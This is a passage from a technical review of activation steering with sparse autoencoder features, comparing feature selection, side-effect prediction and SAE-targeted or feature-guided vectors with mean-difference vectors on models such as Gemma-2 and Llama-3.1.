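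The simpler labels are another reason these scores are hard to compare with those of dense vectors. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels than with Neuronpedia's, which suggests that topics such as "baseball" are easier to write about with any method. Jørgensen and Hansen re-ran prompting and feature steering on Neuronpedia's labels, but they didn't re-run LoRA or any dense vector on the new ones.

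The method also fits labels to features, whereas a user usually starts with a label and needs a feature for it. Of all possible feature-tag pairs, it keeps the 50 that match best, so the average excludes topics without a good feature. AxBench also took its concepts from features, but sampled them without checking how well each label fit.

Finally, the method needs labeled texts, which removes the dictionary's main practical advantage. The same texts would be enough to compute a mean-difference vector for every tag. Steering with the feature and the vector on the same instructions would be an easy and direct test of whether the dictionary adds anything.

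### Why selection by activation worked this time

When Jørgensen and Hansen removed the output-score filter from their method, its scores fell only modestly. Features chosen for what activates them therefore steered fairly well, which seems to contradict Arad and colleagues' view that a feature's activations are a poor guide to how well it steers. The result also differs from AxBench, where choosing the feature that best detected each concept didn't help.

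Simpler labels are not the whole explanation. When Jørgensen and Hansen restored the original Neuronpedia labels to the features their method had selected, those features still steered better than random ones. The way they measured detection may matter. A feature that fires on a large share of the tokens in posts about baseball is likely to represent the topic, while one that fires strongly on a single word may only help predict the next word, like the feature for "primary" that produced "school". The AxBench selection used each feature's highest activation in a text, which doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of feature. Popular topics may also be easier to steer toward under any label.

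The method did not transfer to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer well with features from the Llama Scope SAEs. Cho and colleagues had found that removing a single-word feature from those SAEs usually made little difference to the word's rank, so perhaps each feature represents less of its concept on its own.

### Does sparsity matter?

Jørgensen and Hansen also found that features from sparse and less sparse Gemma Scope SAEs steered about equally well. They present this as a disagreement with Wang and colleagues, who found that the link between interpretability and steering depends on sparsity:

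| Active features per token | 50 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 520 | 820 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's τ | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.18 | −0.22 | −0.05 |

Only the first of these values is clearly different from zero, and each is based on just 15 SAEs. The two findings can also both be true, because the table shows whether more interpretable SAEs steer better than others of similar sparsity, while Jørgensen and Hansen compared how well selected features steer at different sparsity levels.

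In Wang and colleagues' tests, SAEs that explained more of the variance in the activations steered slightly worse (τ = −0.20). Less sparse SAEs usually explain more variance, so sparser ones may be better for steering. Jørgensen and Hansen saw no such difference, perhaps because they needed only 50 good features at a time from dictionaries of about 131,000, and even a dictionary whose features are poor on average could easily contain that many.

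### How much of the gap came from poor selection?

A rough estimate is possible for the original AxBench. In Arad and colleagues' re-run, the strictest filter multiplied the features' score by 1.86 at layer 20 and by 1.21 at layer 31. Applying the same factors to the original scores gives:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Features, original | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Features, estimated with the filter | 0.36 | 0.17 |
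| Mean difference, original | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1, original | 0.630 | 0.401 |

By this estimate, better selection puts features slightly ahead of mean-difference vectors at both layers. It closes a little over a third of the gap to ReFT-r1 at layer 20 and about a tenth at layer 31. The estimate probably overstates how well features do, because the filter removes hard concepts from the features' average but not from the other methods' averages. Jørgensen and Hansen's scores suggest that a better way of choosing features might do more, but nobody can tell how much of their gain would also appear with a dense vector.

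Selected features also scored lower than prompting in both studies that compared the two. Jørgensen and Hansen consider that unsurprising because developers train chat models to follow prompts. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" that makes it less useful in production.

### Do well-chosen features have fewer side effects?

With Jørgensen and Hansen's labels, features expressed the concept almost as well as prompting did, but their overall scores were still lower. These separate scores suggest that most of the remaining shortfall comes from lower relevance or fluency, which are side effects.

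Their examples show how much the damage can vary when steering is strong enough to have a visible effect. With a feature for alcohol, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French but added a warning about drinking. With a feature for China, it answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. With a feature for dinosaurs, it suggested names such as "Dino Pals" for a YouTube channel for students applying to graduate school. The judge gave that last reply full marks for following the instruction, so even the separate scores can fail to show that a reply is useless to the person who asked.

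Wang and colleagues checked whether selecting features made replies less relevant. Instruction scores stayed mostly between 1.5 and 2 out of 2, whether they used all features or selected them by output score or token confidence. The selected features therefore had more of the intended effect than unselected ones, while replies stayed about as relevant. Part of this improvement may come from dropping features that did nothing, however, and the test didn't include dense vectors or measure knowledge or reasoning.

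Selection could still reduce side effects if it found features that need a smaller push, because rescaling would then weaken the rest of the stream less. Arad and colleagues, Jørgensen and Hansen, and Wang and colleagues did not compare how large a push selected features and dense vectors need to produce the same effect.

However, a feature that strongly affects the output may not steer cleanly. O'Brien and colleagues chose their refusal feature for this effect, but steering with it still lowered the model's MMLU score by at least 10 points. The output score and token confidence measure how much a feature affects the output after one neutral prompt, but not what else the feature does or whether it does the same thing after other prompts. Duan therefore treats clean steering as a separate selection criterion and tries to predict it from properties that researchers can measure without steering.

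## Can a feature's side effects be predicted before steering?

A feature's side effects can be partly predicted before steering. Measurements made without steering can predict which features will disturb many others and which will have consistent effects, with rank correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.6. Choosing features by these predictions has helped less, and the benefit varies by model.

### Why crowded directions should disturb more

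Let uⱼ(h) be the activation of feature j in a later layer when the stream at the steered layer is h. Adding αd changes it by

Δuⱼ = uⱼ(h + αd) − uⱼ(h) ≈ α ∇uⱼ(h)·d

The gradient ∇uⱼ(h) is the direction in which a small step raises feature j fastest, and its length measures how sensitive the feature is. Like the earlier approximation for the logits, this one is first-order, so it assumes a linear response and holds only for small α. It implies that steering along a decoder direction disturbs many features if that direction overlaps with many of their gradients.

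Suppose there are 100 later features, and a feature counts as disturbed if its activation changes by more than 0.05. For a direction in a crowded region, the dot product with the gradient might be 0.08 for 40 features and 0.01 for the other 60. For an isolated direction, it might be 0.08 for 5 features and 0.01 for the other 95. At α = 1, the crowded direction disturbs 40 features and the isolated one disturbs 5. At α = 6, both disturb all 100, because even the smallest change is 0.06. Crowding can therefore predict how many features are disturbed much better when steering is weak than when it is strong.

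Gradients change with the prompt, so researchers often use the overlaps between feature directions as a cheap substitute. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, define collateral damage as the average squared movement along other feature directions f. For a push αd, this is

α² × average of (f·d)²

so doubling either the strength or all the overlaps quadruples the damage. They point out that if feature directions form clusters, steering toward a cluster disturbs many features at once.

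Overlap between decoder directions is an imperfect guide to interference, however. Their cosine is symmetric, but Costa and Tolooshams (2026) show in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* that interference through the encoder need not be. Feature j's decoder direction can strongly affect feature i's encoder while the reverse effect is weak. They also argue that overlap matters only when two features are active together, so two features that never occur in the same text could have nearly the same direction without interfering. Steering may remove this protection because it adds a feature's direction to texts where the feature would normally be inactive.

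Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, tested the idea by reducing the crowding. They trained an SAE with a penalty on overlaps between decoder directions, inserted it in the middle of Gemma-2-2B, and fine-tuned the model around it. They then swapped features for first names while the model solved math problems. When they replaced the feature for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua", the model wrote about Aquaman but still reached the correct answer. The penalty made such swaps more isolated without lowering accuracy on GSM8K. This supports the crowding argument, but they changed the language model as well as the SAE, and they swapped features rather than adding a large vector.

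### Predictions for 300 features in four models

Duan tested whether such properties predict side effects in existing models and SAEs. The study sampled 300 features from each of four models and steered with each feature in a mixture of contexts, including some where it was strongly active and some where it was inactive. It then tried to predict the results from four kinds of measurement:

- **Decoder geometry:** the lengths of the encoder and decoder directions, the angle between them, and crowding, which is the average absolute cosine with the nearest other decoder directions.
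- **Activation statistics:** how often and how strongly the feature fires.
- **Co-activation:** how many other features fire with it, and how evenly.
- **Direct effect on the logits:** the size and spread of the effect that the logit lens shows for the decoder direction.

For each model, Duan fitted a regression on four-fifths of the features and predicted the remaining fifth, repeating this until every feature had a prediction. The table gives the rank correlations between predicted and measured values, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It compares predictions from activation strength alone with predictions from a broad set of other measurements. Stability is how consistent the logit changes are across contexts, with opposite changes counted as inconsistent.

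| Model | Stability, from activation strength | Stability, from the broad set | Features disturbed, from activation strength | Features disturbed, from the broad set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.02 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.63 |

The broad set did better in every case, but its Llama result for disturbed features partly reflects how strongly each feature was pushed. Llama's decoder directions vary in length, and Duan added each one at its own length, so longer directions gave stronger pushes. Decoder length alone had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the size of the logit change. When Duan divided the number of disturbed features by that size, the broad set's correlation fell from 0.63 to 0.47. The other three models don't have this problem because their decoder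 directions are all the same length.

Crowding mattered mainly in GPT-2, where it was the best single predictor of how many features steering disturbed, with a correlation of 0.47. Predictions from crowding alone reached 0.43 in GPT-2, but only 0.17 in Gemma and −0.05 in Pythia. In Pythia and Llama, the best single predictor was the size of the direct effect on the logits. The first-order argument could still be right in all four models, since crowding is only a proxy for overlap with the gradients. But because the best predictor differs between models, a user can't apply a rule learned on one model to another.

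### Choosing cleaner features

To test whether a rank correlation of 0.5 is enough to choose features usefully, Duan also trained the regression on some features and used it to rank others by a combination of stability and collateral per unit of effect. Duan then steered on new text with a "clean" group of top-ranked features and a "messy" group of bottom-ranked ones. Each group had 25 to 32 features, and Duan chose them so that the two groups had similar predicted effect sizes. The stability measure in this test doesn't distinguish between forward and backward changes in the logits.

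| Model | Stability, clean | Stability, messy | Collateral per effect, clean | Collateral per effect, messy | Improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 | Both |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.682 | 0.707 | Stability |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.433 | 0.450 | Collateral, slightly |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.209 | 0.281 | Collateral |

The reduction in collateral was 26% in Llama, 13% in GPT-2 and 4% in Gemma. The GPT-2 reduction is the least certain, because it was not statistically significant after the stricter of two corrections for multiple testing. In Pythia, the clean features also had effects about 14% larger than the messy ones, so the groups weren't well matched.

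The comparison with randomly chosen features matters more than the comparison with the messy group, because a user without a screening method would pick an average feature. In Gemma, collateral was almost the same for the clean group (0.433) and the random group (0.434). In GPT-2, clean features were more stable than random ones (0.610 against 0.578), but their lower collateral could be due to chance.

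In the two larger models, even the clean features had inconsistent effects across contexts. A stability of 0.22 means that a typical effect is at an angle of about 77 degrees to the average effect, so a feature's effect in one context is a poor predictor of its effect in another. Screening can rank these features but may not find one that behaves predictably.

Duan ranked features with unrelated meanings, but someone who wants to steer toward weddings can't switch to a feature for commas just because it has fewer side effects. Screening helps only when the dictionary has several features for the same concept and their side effects differ enough.

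### A dictionary four times as wide

Differences between the four models could come from the language models or from their SAEs. To separate the two, Duan repeated the Llama experiment with SAEs of about 128,000 features instead of 32,000, keeping the model, layers and texts the same.

The broad set still predicted steering outcomes better than firing frequency or activation strength did. Averaged over eight measures of stability, effect size and disturbance, its advantage over firing frequency fell only from 0.45 to 0.42, and its advantage over activation strength fell from 0.39 to 0.27. Selecting clean features became less reliable, because although they still had lower collateral per effect than messy ones (0.248 against 0.293), the difference was no longer statistically significant. Ranking features only by their direct effects on the logits gave a clean group that was more stable than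 the messy one (0.258 against 0.210) but did not have lower collateral.

With 25 features per group, this is weak evidence that width caused the change. The drop in the collateral gap, from 0.072 to 0.046, could easily be chance. Duan also replaced the SAE in the later layer with a wider one, so the second experiment counted disturbances among a different set of features. The result does show that a screen that works with one dictionary needs to be retested before use with another, even for the same model.

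### How strong a push does a feature need?

Crowding may also have an advantage, since *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) found that features with many close neighbors often need less strength to change the model's behavior. The researchers selected features that fired more on safety-related prompts than on neutral text. For each feature, they recorded the lowest tested strength that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points on 100 prompts. They compared that strength with the feature's neighbor density, which is the average cosine between its decoder direction and those of its 50 nearest neighbors, and with its highest cosine to any single neighbor.

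The table shows the rank correlation between neighbor density and required strength, among features that reached the 10-point threshold. A negative correlation means that features with higher neighbor density tended to need less strength.

| Model and layer | Depth in the model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 77% | −0.288 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20, wider SAE | 77% | −0.435 |
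| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 85% | −0.512 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 24 | 92% | −0.125 (not significant) |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 48% | −0.546 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 36 | 86% | −0.327 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 47% | −0.188 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 72% | −0.220 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | 50% | about 0 |

Khan and colleagues suggest that steering with a feature that has many close neighbors also pushes the model in those neighbors' directions, which helps induce refusal if the neighbors promote it too. In Gemma-2-9B, the neighbors of easily steered features were 3.4 times as aligned with an average refusal direction as the neighbors of hard-to-steer features. This result is partly circular, because Khan and colleagues computed that direction by averaging the selected features.

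The relationship didn't hold in the deepest layers. At layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, the steering strengths tested were too high and the text collapsed. At layer 36 of Gemma-2-9B, 46% of the features never reached the threshold. On Qwen3-8B, density didn't predict the ranking of the features that worked. The features that failed to reach the threshold tended to be more crowded, so the correlation over all features was positive (0.275), and choosing crowded features on this model would have led to more failures.

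Even where the correlation is strong, it gives only a rough ranking. In Khan and colleagues' regressions, the three measured properties together explained at most 7% of the variance in the logarithm of the required strength, which is too little to set the strength for a particular feature. The study covers only refusal, and its keyword test missed over 40% of the refusals that an independent judge found.

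Crowding increases a feature's overlap with its neighbors, which adds to side effects, but it also lowers the strength needed to steer, which reduces them. By Nguyen and colleagues' formula, a feature with twice the overlaps of another causes the same collateral damage at half the strength, and less damage at lower strengths. Whether crowded features cause fewer side effects for the same change in behavior therefore depends on how quickly the required strength falls as overlap rises, and on whether the neighbors serve the same purpose. Khan and colleagues left side effects to later work, and Duan did not measure how much strength a feature needs to change behavior.

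### From a tiny push to practical steering

Duan steered only one token, with a very small push. In Gemma-2-2B, the push changed the logits by a vector of length about 34, which is typically only 0.07 for each of the 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Khan and colleagues apparently scale their strengths to the size of the residual stream, which is about 75 at layer 22 of the same model. If so, their typical setting of 3 was a push more than 200 times as large as Duan's, and they applied it while the model wrote whole replies.

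The GPT-2 test used strengths of 0.5, 1 and 2. At 2, the clean features kept their advantage in stability, but their advantage in collateral shrank. Stability hardly changed across the three strengths, staying at about 0.603 for the clean group. This suggests that all three were within the range where the first-order approximation works well, so the experiment doesn't show what happens outside that range.

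Evidence from dense vectors suggests that this range can extend to useful strengths. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* measured how behaviors changed as steering grew stronger, up to the point where the text began to degrade. Straight lines fit most of the changes well, and curves typically explained only 6 to 8 percentage points more of the variance. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that the effect of steering stops being linear at larger strengths. Feature steering often needs very large values, so predictions based on small pushes may fail at the strengths users need.

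### Dense vectors can be screened too

Neither Duan nor Khan and colleagues tested a dense vector, so their results can't show that the best-screened features would beat one. Nor is advance prediction an advantage that only features have. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* applies the first-order idea to mean-difference vectors:

predicted effect of steering behavior i on behavior j = (Wvᵢ)·rⱼ

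Here vᵢ is the steering vector, W is a matrix that predicts a later layer's activations from those at the steered layer, and rⱼ is a probe for behavior j. Researchers can train W and the probes on unsteered text alone. For the 10% of effects it predicted to be largest, the method correctly predicted whether the behavior would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It was worse at predicting the size of the effects. Knowing which behaviors are easily disturbed by any vector was more useful for that, but requires earlier steering experiments.

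Other checks predict whether a dense vector will work at all. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) found that contrastive activation addition works better when the activations of its two sets of examples are clearly separated. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* uses the logit lens to choose both the concept and the layer. In two models, steering at the recommended layer redirected the text, while steering at the middle layer, a common default, had no effect. If the forecast for a dense vector is poor, a user can try another layer or collect better examples, whereas a user of a fixed dictionary can only look for another feature.

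## Can low-side-effect vectors be built from measured feature effects?

A dictionary can help to build a better steering vector even if none of its features steers cleanly toward the concept. Researchers measure what many directions do to a model's text, then use those measurements to compute a new direction that should have more of the wanted effect and do less damage. On two small Gemma models, vectors built this way scored higher on average than raw features and mean-difference vectors. But they are dense vectors, so their success doesn't show that features steer cleanly.

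### From measured effects to a steering vector

Chalnev and colleagues introduced this method, SAE-targeted steering, in 2024. It builds on their comparison of steered and unsteered text, which gives a list y of changes in feature activations for each steering direction. They collected these lists for 50,000 directions in Gemma-2-2B, taken from the decoder of a wider SAE at the same layer. Before measuring each direction's effects, they scaled it to raise the model's loss by 0.5.

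They then scaled every direction x to length 1 and fitted a linear map, the effect approximator, that predicts the effects from the direction:

ŷ = xM + b

M has one column of weights for each feature, and b is the same for every direction. Training adjusts both to minimize the squared difference between ŷ and y. To steer toward feature j, they compute

s = Mⱼ/‖Mⱼ‖ − λ·Mb/‖Mb‖

with λ = 1, and scale the result to length 1.

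Mⱼ is the column for feature j. Apart from the constant, the predicted effect on that feature is the dot product x·Mⱼ, which is largest when x points the same way as Mⱼ, the direction of the first term. The other term counteracts the changes in the constant b, which occur whatever the direction of x. Most of the large ones involve features that fire on a large share of all text, such as one that responds to repeated patterns. Mb is the direction whose predicted effects overlap most with b, so subtracting it should reverse some of those changes.

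The formula has no explicit penalty for changing other features. Chalnev and colleagues explain that the penalty comes from how they scaled the training data. Suppose two directions both raise a wedding feature by 0.05 per unit of strength, but one disrupts the model more. The more disruptive direction reaches the loss limit at strength 20 and the other at 60, so their measured effects are 1 and 3. Both enter the training data with length 1, so the less disruptive direction appears three times as effective at raising the wedding feature. Mⱼ therefore favors directions that have a large effect on feature j for a given rise in loss.

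They also tried the more obvious approach of solving for a direction that raises one feature and leaves all the others unchanged. No exact solution exists, so they used the pseudoinverse of M, which gives the closest approximation. In a test on nine topics, these vectors averaged a third of the targeted vectors' score and did slightly worse than raw features. The requirement is probably too strict, since text about any topic also raises related features. Inverting M can also magnify small errors in its weights.

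### A small example

Take a stream with two dimensions and an SAE with two features, one for weddings and one for garbled text. Suppose their columns in M are (4.8, 1.4) and (0, 2). Let b be 0 for weddings and 0.5 for garbled text, because almost any strong push garbles the text a little. The wedding column has length 5, so

M_wedding/‖M_wedding‖ = (0.96, 0.28)

Mb = 0·(4.8, 1.4) + 0.5·(0, 2) = (0, 1)

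s = (0.96, 0.28) − (0, 1) = (0.96, −0.72)

This has length 1.2, and scaling it to length 1 gives (0.8, −0.6). If the wedding feature's decoder direction is (0.6, 0.8), the map predicts these effects:

| Direction | Change in weddings | Change in garbled text |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder direction (0.6, 0.8) | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| Wedding column alone (0.96, 0.28) | 5.0 | 1.06 |
| Targeted vector (0.8, −0.6) | 3.0 | −0.7 |

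The targeted vector has three-quarters of the decoder direction's effect on weddings, but the linear map predicts that text steered with the vector will be less garbled than unsteered text. This prediction could be wrong because the map can't represent effects that depend on the prompt or change with steering strength.

### Nine topics in two models

Chalnev and colleagues tested the method on base models. They scored each method by multiplying behavior by coherence at a range of steering strengths and taking the highest product.

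| Topic | 2B, mean difference | 2B, feature | 2B, targeted | 9B, mean difference | 9B, feature | 9B, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.167 | 0.081 | 0.242 | 0.234 | 0.132 | 0.231 |
| Christian | 0.349 | 0.090 | 0.330 | 0.316 | 0.155 | 0.277 |
| Conspiracy | 0.375 | 0.232 | 0.373 | 0.434 | 0.300 | 0.332 |
| French | 0.268 | 0.059 | 0.319 | 0.320 | 0.327 | 0.420 |
| London | 0.048 | 0.006 | 0.538 | 0.066 | 0.112 | 0.314 |
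| Love | 0.304 | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.337 | 0.116 | 0.271 |
| Praise | 0.133 | 0.265 | 0.284 | 0.197 | 0.374 | 0.519 |
| Want to die | 0.128 | 0.065 | 0.187 | 0.152 | 0.165 | 0.127 |
| Wedding | 0.177 | 0.263 | 0.543 | 0.222 | 0.285 | 0.549 |
| Average | 0.217 | 0.129 | 0.360 | 0.253 | 0.218 | 0.338 |

In Gemma-2-2B, targeted vectors scored highest on seven topics. The mean difference scored highest on the Christian topic and was practically tied on conspiracy. Raw features scored lowest on average, but higher than the mean difference on praise and weddings.

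The London topic strongly affects the averages. Neither the mean difference nor the feature made the model mention London, even at high strengths, whereas the targeted vector produced passages about the National Portrait Gallery and a family home in north London. Without this topic, the averages would be 0.338 for targeted vectors and 0.238 for mean differences, so the targeted vectors' lead would shrink by about 30%. The targeted vector also had a side effect at strengths well above its best, where the model wrote almost entirely about London fashion shows and art exhibitions.

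The advantage is less consistent in Gemma-2-9B, where the mean difference won on four topics and tied on anger. Raw features beat the mean difference on five of the nine topics there but had a lower average. The 9B dictionary had no feature for London alone, so Chalnev and colleagues combined features for large cities, cities in general and the United Kingdom.

Part of the targeted vectors' lead may come from the Mb term. Coherence normally falls as steering gets stronger, but with targeted vectors it first rose from 0.64 to about 0.71. Steering with −Mb alone produced a similar rise, and random vectors did not. Chalnev and colleagues warn that the text may not have been more coherent, because −Mb also put a proper noun in almost every passage and the judge may score such text higher. An artifact of this size would inflate a score by about 11%, far less than the 66% lead over mean differences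 in the 2B model. Subtracting Mb from the mean-difference vectors too would still be worthwhile, since this correction doesn't require a targeted feature.

Chalnev and colleagues also found a way to steer toward features missing from the SAE used to measure effects. They used M and the decoder directions to compute a single rotation that should turn any decoder direction from that layer into a good steering vector. With the same constant term subtracted, the rotated vectors averaged 0.312 in Gemma-2-2B and beat the targeted vectors on four topics. If one rotation improves so many decoder directions, those directions probably differ systematically from effective steering directions.

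### Targeting several features at once

*Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* replaces the single target feature with a weighted group. Soo, Guang and colleagues start, as for a mean-difference vector, with texts that show the wanted behavior and texts that don't. They encode both sets with the SAE, average each feature's activation over each set, and subtract. Then they filter the result:

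- They drop features that fire on more than 1% of tokens, because these tend to dominate the difference without being specific to the topic.
- They drop features that fire most strongly on the marker at the start of a text.
- They keep only the features with the largest positive differences, between one and eight of them depending on the topic.

They had planned to keep the largest negative differences as well, but including them often made steering worse. They suggest that texts showing a behavior have a lot in common, while texts without it can be about anything, so suppressing the features of the latter may remove language the model needs.

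The remaining differences become weights on the columns of Chalnev and colleagues' map. For love in Gemma-2-2B, the two largest differences were 3.09, for expressions of love, and 1.75, for love and emotional connection. If the method kept only these two, it would use

0.64·M₁ + 0.36·M₂

scale this to length 1, and subtract the constant term as before. With a single feature, the method reduces to SAE-targeted steering.

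Soo and colleagues repeated the nine-topic test and obtained these average scores:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Single feature | 0.140 | 0.227 |
| Mean difference | 0.220 | 0.273 |
| Targeted, one feature | 0.365 | 0.347 |
| Feature-guided, several features | 0.470 | 0.398 |

The feature-guided vectors scored highest on eight topics in the 2B model but only four in the 9B model. More than half of their 9B lead over single-feature targeting came from one topic, love. Soo and colleagues also gave them an advantage by running a separate search for the best number of features for each topic, using the same kind of score.

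The filters leave some target features that seem unrelated to the concept. In the list for praise, the feature with the largest difference is labelled "sentence starters and transitional phrases", ahead of one for positive feedback. The vector still scored 0.591 on praise in the 2B model, compared with 0.170 for the mean difference. Either the label is wrong or the unrelated feature did little harm.

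Results on knowledge tests are less favorable, because the strength that maximizes the score for topic and coherence can be high enough to damage knowledge. The decline in MMLU accuracy mentioned earlier became sharp above a strength of about 50 in the 2B model, but the feature-guided love vector scored best at 80 and Chalnev and colleagues' London vector at 100.

All the vectors in this test had length 1, so equal strength meant an equally large change to the model's activations. As strength increased, the feature-guided vectors reduced accuracy no faster than the others, and they usually steered more effectively at their best strength. This suggests that they do less damage for the same effect, but Soo and colleagues didn't compare the methods at equal effect. They also ran the knowledge tests for only three topics: anger, Christian evangelism and conspiracy.

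### Why an SAE can't simply read a dense vector

Soo and colleagues encode each text before subtracting. Subtracting first and running the mean-difference vector through the SAE would be simpler but fails, for reasons Mayne, Yang and Mahdi explain in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* Their main example is a vector for corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction, which they computed from 340 pairs of prompts for the chat version of Gemma-2-2B.

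One problem is that a mean-difference vector is much shorter than the activation vectors on which the SAE trained, so the encoder's offsets dominate the result. The most active feature for the corrigibility vector had a value of 95.0, and the same feature had a value of 89.1 for a vector of zeros. Four of the five most active features were the same for both vectors.

Making the vector longer doesn't solve this. Activation vectors share some components regardless of the text, and the encoder's offsets cancel them. In the example, ordinary activations have a large negative component along the most active feature's direction, and an offset of about 86 brings the feature back to around zero. Subtracting one set of activations from another removes the shared components, but the encoder still adds its offset, so the feature looks highly active.

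The other problem is that the SAE sets negative values to zero. Of the features that fired on either side of the prompt pairs, 51.2% fired more strongly on the side without the behavior, so the steering vector should have negative values for about half of the relevant features.

A vector that points backward along one feature's direction can even make an unrelated feature look active. One feature fired on the prompts without corrigibility and not on those with it, so the vector pointed backward along its direction. Another feature rarely fired on either set, but its direction was nearly opposite to the first feature's (cosine −0.82), so the SAE showed it as active.

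Mayne and colleagues proposed encoding the two sides separately and subtracting their feature values, which is the method Soo and colleagues use. This keeps the inputs within the SAE's normal range and allows negative differences, but it introduces the SAE's reconstruction error twice. When Conmy and Nanda rebuilt their wedding vector this way, it had a clearly worse trade-off than the original at medium strengths and a slightly better one at low and high strengths.

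Two other methods avoid running a dense vector through an ordinary SAE's encoder. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) studied task vectors, which make a model perform a task such as translation without examples in the prompt. Running these vectors through an SAE produced mostly irrelevant features and weakened their effect. Vectors rebuilt by optimizing the feature values directly worked about as well as the originals up to layer 14 of the first Gemma 2B model. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) trains a new SAE on steering vectors. Its decoder has no constant term, so every rebuilt vector is a sum of learned directions.

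### Cleaning a dense vector

An SAE can also help to find and remove impurities in an existing dense vector. Conmy and Nanda had made their wedding vector from two prompts of different lengths, which they padded with spaces, and the SAE revealed two strong features for spaces. They removed these from the original vector by projection. For a direction d of length 1, this means

v ← v − (v·d)d

Removing a known impurity from the vector improved the trade-off between producing wedding words and raising the model's loss on ordinary text. It also got rid of stray double spaces in the steered text. But a vector built from only the features that looked relevant performed worse than the original.

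Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, automated the search for relevant features. They score each feature by how much its average activation differs between the two sets of examples, divided by the sum of its variances:

score = |z̄⁺ − z̄⁻| / (σ₊² + σ₋²)

One method multiplies the activations of the highest-scoring features by a factor m, decodes the result, and adds back the reconstruction error. It then uses these altered activations to compute a mean-difference vector or train a linear probe.

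Despite the name, nothing is removed. Working through the formulas for a mean-difference vector gives

v′ = v + (m − 1) × [sum of (z̄ⱼ⁺ − z̄ⱼ⁻)dⱼ over the selected features]

so the method keeps the original vector and adds a large multiple of the selected features. Take the earlier vector w_wedding + 0.5·w_cheerful and let m be 10. If the method selects only the wedding feature, the vector becomes 10·w_wedding + 0.5·w_cheerful, and the unwanted share of its squared length falls from 20% to 0.25%. If it also selects the cheerfulness feature, the vector becomes 10·w_wedding + 5·w_cheerful and is exactly as impure as before. Cheerfulness does differ between the two sets of texts, so the score could easily select it.

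Zhao and colleagues tested six concepts, including flattery, corrigibility and positive product reviews, with 50 prompts each. They measured success as the increase in the share of replies with the wanted behavior. The averages were:

| Vector | Llama-3.1-8B, original | Llama-3.1-8B, with SAE | Gemma-2-2B, original | Gemma-2-2B, with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 19.0 points | 25.7 points | 9.0 points | 10.0 points |
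| Linear probe | 9.7 points | 18.7 points | 6.7 points | 10.3 points |

The improvement was substantial in Llama, but for mean differences in Gemma it was half a reply per concept. Zhao and colleagues tried up to 35 combinations of m and the number of selected features in Llama. If they chose the best combination using the same 50 prompts, some of the gain could be due to luck. In another test, amplifying the unselected features usually reduced success, which suggests that the features selected by the score are useful.

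Their only measure of side effects was relevance, which hardly changed on average. They rated relevance only for replies that showed the intended behavior, so the measure misses damage to the other replies.

*Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called SAE-RSV. It starts with a mean-difference vector computed from only 50 pairs of examples. GPT-4o mini then uses feature labels to classify the features that fire more on the positive examples. On average, it classified 104 features as irrelevant to the behavior and 7.6 as relevant. SAE-RSV subtracts a weighted average of the irrelevant features from the vector and adds about ten relevant ones that the examples missed. The results below are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, averaged over five behaviors. Entropy measures how varied the wording is, and lower values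 mean more repetition.

| Vector | Success | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 37.6% | 7.30 |
| Mean difference | 45.6% | 7.13 |
| Irrelevant features subtracted | 49.2% | 7.02 |
| Missing features added | 52.8% | 7.24 |
| Both | 56.4% | 7.12 |

Adding missing features raised success twice as much as removing irrelevant ones. Removing irrelevant features also made the text slightly more repetitive, contrary to the purity argument. The subtraction may remove too much, because it weights features by their activation on the positive examples, not by the difference in activation between the positive and negative examples. A feature that is equally active on both is almost absent from the mean difference, so subtracting it would add that feature to the vector with a negative sign.

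The gains are probably somewhat inflated too. The reported 98% success rate for corrigibility is the highest of 25 combinations of settings, which averaged 90.4%. The model already scored 88% without steering.

### A budget for unusual text

A method from November 2026 also tries to limit how far steering moves a model away from ordinary text. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, describes a set of texts by how often each SAE feature fires on it. If a feature fires with probability p in one set and q in another, the difference between the sets for that feature is

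H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

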